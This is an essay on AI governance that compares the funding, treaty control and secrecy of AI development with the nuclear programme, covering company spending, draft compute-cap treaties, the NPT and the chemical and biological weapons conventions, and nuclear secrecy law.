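Company spending is now far above the 2016 figures. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. Fitzgerald's four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, about five times the wartime cost of the Manhattan Project after inflation. These totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so they overstate spending on AI.

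Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to publish its spending commitments when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In a filing of 2 November 2026, it disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, 2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (*Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, EconoTimes, 2026).

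These are promises to buy or lease, and they run for almost two decades. About half the total is due by the end of 2030, and $70.7 billion is due within 12 months of September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so the next year's commitments are slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Adding the $900.9 billion to Amazon's and Google's spending could count the same data centre twice, because Anthropic rents computing power from both.

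In the 1940s, no company would have taken a financial risk like this on fissile material, because it had only one possible buyer. Anthropic has many customers, and investors were eager to share the risk. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, the most any company had raised in an IPO.

### Military money in early AI

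Before private funding came to dominate AI, the US military paid for much of the early research. In the late 1950s the Navy funded the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) millions of dollars for a computing project that included the university's AI group. ARPA also supported the AI groups at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which together with MIT's led American AI research for the next two decades.

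At first the agency let these researchers choose most of their own problems. In 1969 Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and money for open-ended work on AI became harder to get. Pentagon money for AI returned in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on projects that included a self-driving military vehicle and an automated assistant for pilots.

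In September 2018 DARPA promised more than $2 billion for AI over several years. Greg Allen, who co-wrote the 2017 report, compared this with China's willingness to spend billions and called it "the first time the U.S. has done the same" (Allen 2018). Adjusted for inflation, the 1980s programme was about as large.

Some of this public money led fairly directly to commercial products. Siri came out of a DARPA project at SRI, a research institute in California, before Apple bought it in 2010. DARPA also held races for driverless cars, and Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team in 2005, later started Google's driverless car project.

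The Pentagon paid for a large part of early AI research, so saying that governments funded the bomb and companies funded AI is inaccurate, at least for the United States before about 2010. But military funding gave the government much less control over AI than it had over nuclear work, where it had claimed ownership of the patents and the plutonium. The government ended up owning very little of the AI research it funded. The laboratories mostly published their findings, and a 1980 law let universities and small companies keep the patents on inventions they made with federal money.

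### From universities to companies

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their three-person company in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014. Other companies hired heavily from universities.

The AGI survey offers only modest support for the common description of this shift as a loss of academic talent. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought universities had lost projects mainly because the projects' leaders left, and they gave five examples. One of the five leaders had moved to technology companies and another to an organisation called the AI Foundation. The other three had retired, taken a post at another university or joined a different AGI project.

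The cost of computing probably did more to keep universities out. The computing power used to train notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude, and Stanford HAI finds the highest figures in industry. A professor could buy two graphics cards with a research grant, but few universities could pay for even one of today's large training runs. This matters for the comparison with the bomb because governments, at least in the richest countries, could afford one. Their absence from the list of notable models therefore reflects a choice about what to build, while universities are limited mostly by money.

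### Government as customer and supplier

Developers still need governments, including as customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That is a large sum compared with the Pentagon's AI contracts in 2016, but only slightly more than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. An AI company can survive losing a contract of this size, though losing the government's goodwill might do more harm.

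Governments have more control over physical inputs. AI data centres worldwide can draw 29.6 gigawatts, which Stanford HAI compares to New York state's peak demand. To build one in the United States, a developer needs land, permission to build and usually a grid connection from a regulated utility. Federal agencies own a good deal of suitable land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres and new power plants, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium.

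Public money also helped start TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all the leading AI chips. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of the company's starting capital in 1987.

A government that controls permits and electricity can delay or stop a data centre. These controls don't let it see what the developer is training there, and the developer may find a more welcoming government elsewhere. The wartime state had more control over nuclear development because it owned the enrichment plants.

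### The Chinese state and its developers

Most of the figures so far are American, as were most of the companies the writers had in mind. The Chinese government announced in July 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, as the Congressional Research Service noted the following year. Later in 2017 the science ministry assigned Baidu to lead in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. The state chose national priorities but left much of the work to these companies, all of which were already commercial businesses listed on stock exchanges.

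China's central and local governments also invest through "guidance funds", which buy stakes in favoured industries and try to attract private investors alongside them. According to 2026 AI Index figures cited by Virtual Uncle, a technology blog, private investment in AI in a single year was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, while guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Even if the funds had spent all of that in the past ten years, they would have added about $18 billion a year, bringing China's total to only around a tenth of the American one. That estimate leaves out other kinds of state support, such as government purchases and cheap electricity, as well as what large companies spend from their own profits.

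The state's role varies from one Chinese developer to another. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, has taken money from the investment funds of several cities. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early models. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, released 11 of China's 30 notable models in 2025, and private companies released most of the others.

The contrast with the bomb applies fairly well to who owns AI in China, but less well to who makes decisions about it. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Officials can therefore influence a private company's products without funding them or owning much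 of the business.

Public institutions also built some large models before 2023. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit with government backing, presented Wu Dao 2.0. It had ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it used only some of them at a time, so the comparison overstates its advantage. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained an open model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Neither project gave public institutions a lasting lead.

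The writers who drew this contrast relied too much on the United States when they moved from who builds AI to who can control it. Zaidi and Dafoe expected the private sector to keep advancing AI whatever governments did. By the time their study appeared, Chinese regulators had already halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the government ordered companies that tutored children in core school subjects to become nonprofits, which destroyed most of a very profitable industry within months. China's leaders want AI to grow and have not treated its developers this way, but being entirely private gave the tutoring companies almost no protection.

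## Can treaties between governments control what companies build?

A treaty binds the governments that join it. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, each government gave orders to its own armed forces. An AI company is not a party to the treaties its government signs, so the government has to turn its promise into rules the company must obey.

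Controlling companies by treaty normally takes five steps. First, governments agree to prevent some activity anywhere in their territory, whoever carries it out. Each legislature then makes the activity a crime or requires a licence for it. A national agency issues the licences and collects reports from firms. Inspectors from that agency or an international body check the reports on site. Finally, courts punish firms that break the law, and other governments put pressure on any state that tolerates violations.

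Treaties can lead to laws that extend far into private life. To carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, Congress passed a law in 1998 that made it a crime for anyone in the United States to make, possess or use a chemical weapon. Federal prosecutors later used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist who had spread toxic chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault.

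### A cap on training, followed into one company

Several proposals would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step by a chip. These proposals limit computation because a developer can estimate it before training. Limiting what a model can do would be better, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance.

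In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the most ambitious AI work, released a complete draft treaty with a cap of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is low. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about twenty times that much computation, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

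Suppose a company in Texas owns 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and wants to train a model with half the permitted maximum.

The treaty restricts the company only if the United States joins and accepts a duty to stop any entity in its jurisdiction from exceeding the cap. If other countries don't join, the company can try to move the work abroad. To prevent this, the draft would deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which helps only if the members control the supply.

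Congress then has to pass a law to carry out the treaty, a step that can take years and weaken the treaty's terms. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but international inspectors did not begin visiting its chemical companies until 2000 because the legislation and regulations were late. Congress also let the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. An AI company could lobby for similar exceptions. It might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment if the government took its chips.

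Delay would make the cap less effective because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 under the cap in a little less than three years. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, which is a much more intrusive rule than the cap.

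Once the law is in force, the company must register its chips. Within 120 days, the government must give an international technical body the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The company can't move them without two weeks' notice. Before training, it must disclose all its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

It could avoid this by hiding chips. The rules cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the cap, so it poses little threat alone. Many small clusters working together would be a threat, and the draft forbids networking them to get around the limit. Scher and colleagues think governments can find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty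 below 100.

The declared site is also hard to inspect. At the speed the draft assumes, all 20,000 chips running together would pass the cap in about 14 hours. IAEA inspectors aim to detect within a month whether 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, have gone missing, but a violation at the data centre could start and finish between monthly visits. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring, which could include cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating some of the company's declared computations to see whether the results match. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off.

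If the company cheats and an inspector catches it during the training run, the government can stop the run and prosecute. Once the model is finished, police can't be sure they have found every copy of its files, whereas they can seize stolen plutonium and put it back in a vault.

This assumes that the government wants to catch the company. It may prefer to ignore the violation, particularly if it thinks its rival is doing the same. Other members could then impose sanctions, and the draft would ultimately let them disrupt the project. Who owns the data centre would not matter much at that stage, because the dispute would be between states.

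### Three treaties that reach private industry

The safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, are the model that writers on AI mention most often. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how they work. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the material, compare each plant's layout with its declared design, and use surveillance between visits. They depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret plants.

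Private ownership has not prevented nuclear inspections. Utilities and fuel companies keep many of the records that inspectors check. In the European Union, a public body, the European Atomic Energy Community, formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian plants, and the operators have the right to use them, but who owns the material makes little difference to how inspectors measure it.

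Companies influenced the rules for nuclear inspections. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would leak industrial secrets and put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. In 1967 President Johnson offered to place American civilian plants under safeguards too, to show that inspection would not harm business. The standard agreement that followed limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. This was a sensible concession to industry, but inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, and Iraq came close to building a bomb. Governments then approved stronger powers, and Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system.

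The NPT is a seriously limited model for AI because it requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections of civilian plants voluntarily. A comparable AI treaty would leave out most of the companies it needed to cover.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to industry in every member country, including the great powers. It sorts chemicals by their danger and commercial use. Companies can make nerve agents only in tiny amounts for purposes such as research. They can trade thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas, but above certain quantities their government must declare it and admit inspectors. Many large plants that make ordinary organic chemicals are also open to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspectorate, carries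 out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year.

Negotiators wrote protections for trade secrets into the inspection rules. When another member demands an inspection on suspicion of a violation, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, remove papers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. The main American chemical trade association helped design the inspection system and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. It had a commercial reason to want ratification, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out.

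The convention's worst failure involved a government, Syria, which joined in 2013, did not declare its full programme, and used nerve gas again in 2017. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but in the treaty's first 25 years none did.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then built a vast secret weapons programme, partly within an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would provide for declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, and the negotiations collapsed.

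Commercial secrecy was one of the American government's reasons for opposing the protocol. The pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against intrusive visits out of a real concern that a sample from a fermentation tank might give away a valuable strain of microbe. American officials also wanted to protect secret work on defences against biological attack, and argued that the protocol would fail to catch determined cheats. That last objection was fairly strong, because a weapons programme can grow its stock from a tiny sample in equipment that a vaccine factory uses every day. An inspector may see the whole plant and still not know what it is for.

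| | NPT safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Nuclear material, through their government | Listed chemicals and some general production, through their government | Nothing directly under the treaty |
| Who inspects | IAEA | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Nobody |
| Where inspection is compulsory | Members without nuclear weapons | All members | Nowhere |
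| Protection for trade secrets | Routine access only at agreed points | Covered equipment, limited sampling, confidentiality rules | Negotiators could not agree on inspections |
| Major failure | Secret plants went undetected, notably in Iraq | Syria hid part of its programme | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |

The chemical industry supported inspections while the pharmaceutical industry helped defeat them, even though both were private, profitable and full of secrets. Ownership alone therefore predicts little about whether an industry will accept inspections. It mattered more whether inspectors could learn something useful without taking away the product, and whether companies would lose business if their country refused to join.

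Large-scale AI training looks more like chemical production in this respect, since it needs an easily spotted facility that runs for weeks. The trained model is more like the microbe, because someone can carry its weights, the numbers that make it work, out of the building on a storage device. An inspector who can read the weights has access to the company's most valuable asset.

### What private development adds to the problem

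In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre argue that arms control succeeds only if states want it and it is feasible. Whether states want it depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror or the instability it causes. They list development by private industry among the features that make AI hard to control.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. For a bomb, this is fissile material. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China. Horowitz and Kahn expect today's few suppliers to lose their dominance as Chinese firms catch up. Export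 controls may speed this up by giving China a reason to develop substitutes.

Most of this has little to do with who owns the laboratories, but the profit motive depends on it. AI companies usually make money by getting their models to as many customers as possible, and some release the weights for anyone to download. A government that owned a dangerous model would have less reason to spread it.

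Once a company publishes a model's weights, governments can no longer control the model by regulating one owner. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded their proposed cap by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public. Their draft treaty would let people keep running these models and would limit only large-scale further training. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that freely available models a little behind the best are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, a treaty aimed at a few leading companies would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

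Global competition also discourages any one country from restraining its own companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they thought it might take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up. These are rough guesses, and catching up with today's leaders is not the same as reaching superintelligence, but they suggest why each government would worry about pausing first.

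Lobbying is harder to assess because companies do not always oppose treaties. DuPont, which built Hanford, was also the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It fought regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986, the year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. By then it expected to sell substitutes. An AI company under a training cap could keep selling its existing models but would have no comparable replacement for the better ones it had planned.

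*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, a conclusion similar to Kissinger and Allison's. If AI is as useful to armies as many governments believe, states' reluctance to restrict such technology is a bigger obstacle than corporate lobbying.

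### Why companies may be easier to bind than states

A treaty that requires each state to restrain firms at home uses powers that states already have. A government can fine a company, imprison its directors, cut off its electricity or close it down, but it cannot do these things to a rival government without risking a war. In the nuclear case, the governments that held the most dangerous technology were the ones that had to agree to give it up.

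An international regime would also have relatively few companies to restrain. Belfield thinks it could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because each new generation of leading models costs far more than the last. He expects training costs to reach tens of billions of dollars, which no university or start-up could afford. The developers depend on even fewer suppliers. Many steps in the production of AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each category of dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries.

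According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

The comparison with nuclear suppliers is useful but more limited than Belfield suggests. It covers equipment with civilian uses, such as pumps or special metals, but the world's control over bombs rests mainly on the fissile material that this equipment helps to make. A few chip factories can also make millions of chips, which someone then has to track. Because most of the important suppliers are in the United States or friendly places, China may see control of chips as an American weapon and build its own supply chain, much as Horowitz and Kahn predict.

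Still, concentration gives governments a way to reward companies that comply. Belfield proposes that governments allow a company to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. At first, the company would notify the government before each major training run. Later, it would submit a risk assessment, meet security standards and accept audits of its data centres. Eventually, a regulator might decide whether the company could release the model. Companies that refused oversight would struggle to buy the chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan becomes much less attractive if developers learn to build leading models with fewer chips or with chips spread across many places.

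Baker is cautiously optimistic after looking at inspections. Nuclear agreements also had to restrict companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information and track dual-use items across whole countries. Negotiators had to consider companies' costs and competitiveness. He argues that each main foreseeable problem in checking how AI chips are used could become about as difficult as one nuclear inspectors have already managed.

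Baker's conclusion depends on preparation. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to verify what a chip is doing without revealing the company's data or code. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand later. Baker notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, and that safeguards began with research reactors before covering all of a country's nuclear plants. By his rough calculation, direct inspection costs for data centres would be similar to or lower than those for nuclear safeguards.

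Baker considers only industrial-scale training on specialised chips, so his optimism does not extend to models people have already downloaded. He also notes that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority in 2023 and might not accept expensive inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues are less hopeful, saying that some problems in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. They suggest that governments reconsider an international monopoly, an idea found in proposals such as the Baruch Plan of 1946. One joint project would need less intrusive monitoring but would reduce national sovereignty.

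The disagreement is partly about what a treaty has to achieve. A treaty that must keep dangerous models from ever spreading has little chance of working, because software is so easy to copy. The chance is considerably better if the treaty only has to slow the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, provided that their governments want them to slow down.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

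*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included two Microsoft employees, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. National regulators would license and inspect AI companies, so foreign inspectors would not have to enter them.

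Aviation works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, and governments apply them to airlines and pilots. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's supervision falls short, it can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States. The ban can apply even to safe airlines, which gives them a reason to press their government for better regulation.

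For AI, members could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries chips. They might also require every certified country to impose these restrictions, so that a government that went easy on an offender would risk its own market access. Companies that hope to sell worldwide would want their home country to be certified, which would put pressure on governments to comply.

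One possible standard would require a licence to develop or release any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues later chose the same figure as the threshold for an outright ban, so the threshold alone is a poor measure of a treaty's severity.

Having each country regulate its own companies protects their secrets from foreign governments. Trager and colleagues took the risk of leaks seriously because some states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology. But each country then has to trust the others' regulators, who may be reluctant to restrict a national champion. The plan also excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government that disliked the limits could avoid them by bringing a company's most advanced project under military control.

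Horowitz and Kahn also recommend the aviation body as a model. They disagree with Trager's group about how much governments can achieve by controlling chips, but both would rely on common standards and national enforcement.

### A ban with private owners

The 2025 draft on superintelligence is much more demanding, though it still leaves companies privately owned. It targets any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Large data centres could stay where they are under the same owners, who could keep running existing models for customers. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators station inspectors permanently at commercial power plants.

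The rules on research go beyond anything in the chemical treaty. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers and punish forbidden work. International officials could interview people who had once worked on banned subjects and monitor where they were employed. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to make this conceivable. But many of those people work for companies and have never held a government job or a security clearance.

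The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and either could veto decisions by the technical body. This reflects where the leading companies are. Other countries may object, and nuclear history gives them a reason. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals are unlikely to accept as fair any plan that locks in one nation's technological lead. Other countries could also see a plan that locks in two nations' leads as unfair.

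Trade secrets would get less protection than under the chemical weapons treaty. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, and the technical body would have to log and limit access. But a company would have to show all its training code to officials who answer partly to a foreign rival. Scher and colleagues, who describe themselves as inexperienced in international law, concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They suggest starting with transparency measures and building up in stages.

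### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, some of the people such a treaty would restrain asked for help making one possible. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which they signed, said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

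Stan (2026) reported on the letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signers soon reached 1,171. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signers wanted the means to slow development if it became necessary, but they did not propose a limit, a date or a treaty. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) put the request more strongly than the letter did.

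The letter fits Maas's expectation that organised experts can help bring about arms control. It also makes the AI industry look a little more like the chemical companies that supported inspections than the drug companies that opposed them. The comparison is imperfect, because a trade association speaks for its members, while the comments accompanying the letter are personal and do not necessarily represent any employer. Supporting research into tools is also easy. A company's leaders might oppose a rule that stopped their next model, or might welcome one that held back smaller competitors.

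John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved. Companies could do some of this work quickly, such as agreeing on how to measure automated research. An agreement to slow down would be riskier, because American competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. Companies might need the government's permission to make such an agreement.

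## Can governments impose secrecy on research they do not own?

A treaty inspector would want an AI company to disclose more of its work, while a security official might want it to disclose less, especially to foreigners. The American government chose secrecy for nuclear research, and Congress wrote rules that applied even to people who had never taken government money.

### Compartments, clearances and Restricted Data

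Nuclear secrecy began without the government. Szilard persuaded some colleagues to hold back papers, and from June 1940 a committee of scientists reviewed work on fission before journals printed it. One withheld paper reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. As Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

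In 1940, the civilian scientists who ran the government's defence research committee adopted compartmentalisation, a rule that people should receive only the secret information their particular job required. Quist thinks this helped convince the armed forces that academics could keep a secret. Groves later enforced the rule strictly across the Manhattan Project. Officials also checked whether staff were trustworthy before clearing them to handle secrets. Compartmentalisation significantly delayed the work at least once, and allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge.

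In 1946 Congress created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material for power. Congress added weapon design in 1954. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it enters the category the moment it exists, without any decision by an official, and officials can only remove it.

Unlike other classified information, Restricted Data doesn't require an official's decision to classify it, and the government doesn't have to own it, control it or have had it produced. In Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that if a citizen scribbled a bomb design on a napkin, the government could in theory claim the napkin. People may lawfully think of such a design, but they can't share it with anyone who lacks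 authorisation, and without a clearance they may have no right to keep it. Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* (2021) is a history of American nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) that about three people probably drafted the Restricted Data clause.

Private owners mostly complied with government secrecy. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped research on gas centrifuges at the Atomic Energy Commission's request. In 2001 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers, classified parts of SILEX, a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed, and the owners did not object. Secrecy News at first called the classification the only case of its kind, then corrected itself after an official recalled at least one more.

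These cases are weak evidence that the law could restrain an unwilling owner, because a company that hopes to enrich uranium needs licences and goodwill from the government that is asking it to keep quiet.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The Progressive, a small political magazine, was less willing to cooperate. In 1979 it planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had little training in physics. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the design. His drawings were fairly accurate, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021). The government sued to stop publication.

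American courts are very reluctant to ban a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) thought Morland's article was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical and the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment. He considered the most important difference to be that Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing Restricted Data.

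Warren accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some failed approaches and build one faster. After reading the experts' statements, he concluded that the article contained important concepts he could not find in public sources. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. Because of this "disparity of risk", he issued a preliminary injunction on 28 March 1979.

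This argument could justify suppressing almost anything remotely connected to a catastrophe. To apply it sensibly, a judge has to estimate how much publication would increase the danger, and the experts in this case disagreed sharply about that.

The injunction did not keep the secret for long. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how government physicists wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the design in another letter, which a newspaper published. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared that November.

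No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows Congress to make private ideas secret. In 1998 the Department of Energy restricted its own use of the power to classify privately generated information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could use it, and the department had to publish a notice each time.

### What Soviet spies gained

Unlike the magazine writers, who worked outside the secrecy system, spies in the Manhattan Project had passed its checks. Ord uses these spies to estimate how long a well-guarded project can keep its ideas secret. The Soviet Union obtained perhaps 10,000 typed pages on the bomb. Its best sources included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist there. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

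Efforts to keep research secret sometimes revealed information. Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the journals. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves released an official account, the Smyth Report, to define what former staff could and could not discuss. The first edition mentioned a problem called reactor poisoning, in which by-products absorb neutrons and can stall the reactor. Editors removed the sentence from the second edition, but the Soviets compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem mattered.

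They also learned from Hiroshima that the bomb worked, which was even more valuable because it meant their money would not be wasted. AI companies give their rivals the same assurance whenever they release a better model, even if they keep its design secret.

Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, two to three years later than it did. The historian Michael Gordin argued that Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously that it may have saved them no time, though it did spare them much uncertainty. Nobody can settle the exact figure, but a saving of a few years is plausible.

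Wellerstein doubts that written secrets have often decided whether a country got the bomb. He thinks politics, expense, treaties and sabotage explain more of the successes and failures, but he doesn't dismiss the argument that secrecy might add some delay and so give diplomats more time.

Ord estimates that important ideas leaked from the American and British nuclear programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If AI ideas leak at a similar rate, a rival will be close behind, and the leader will have almost no time to spend on safety. That would be a problem for any developer that planned to make its systems more capable first and work on safety and control shortly before they reached general intelligence. Ord therefore wants safety research to proceed alongside work on capabilities.

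He acknowledges that the Soviets had unusual advantages, especially the many educated people abroad who sympathised with communism. But his conclusion doesn't depend on spies being so successful again, because a leader would be just as short of time if its rivals read its papers, hired its staff or had the same idea independently.

### Which laws could reach AI research

No American law makes AI research secret from the moment it is created, so officials who wanted to keep it secret would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. One is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which applies when someone seeks a patent. The patent commissioner can show the application to defence and energy officials. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime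 an order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. Anyone who disobeys it can face up to two years in prison.

The Act covers inventions that the government neither funded nor owns, but officials have mostly used it on the government's own work. *“Sensitive But Unclassified” and Other Federal Security Controls* (Knezo, 2003) reports 4,792 orders in force in the 2002 fiscal year, 37 of them issued to individual private inventors. An AI company can avoid the process by not applying for a patent, and it may have little reason to apply if it wants to keep a training method from its competitors.

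Officials can also classify work that an agency pays for. They could classify a model that a company built under a Pentagon contract, but such contracts are a small part of the leading developers' business.

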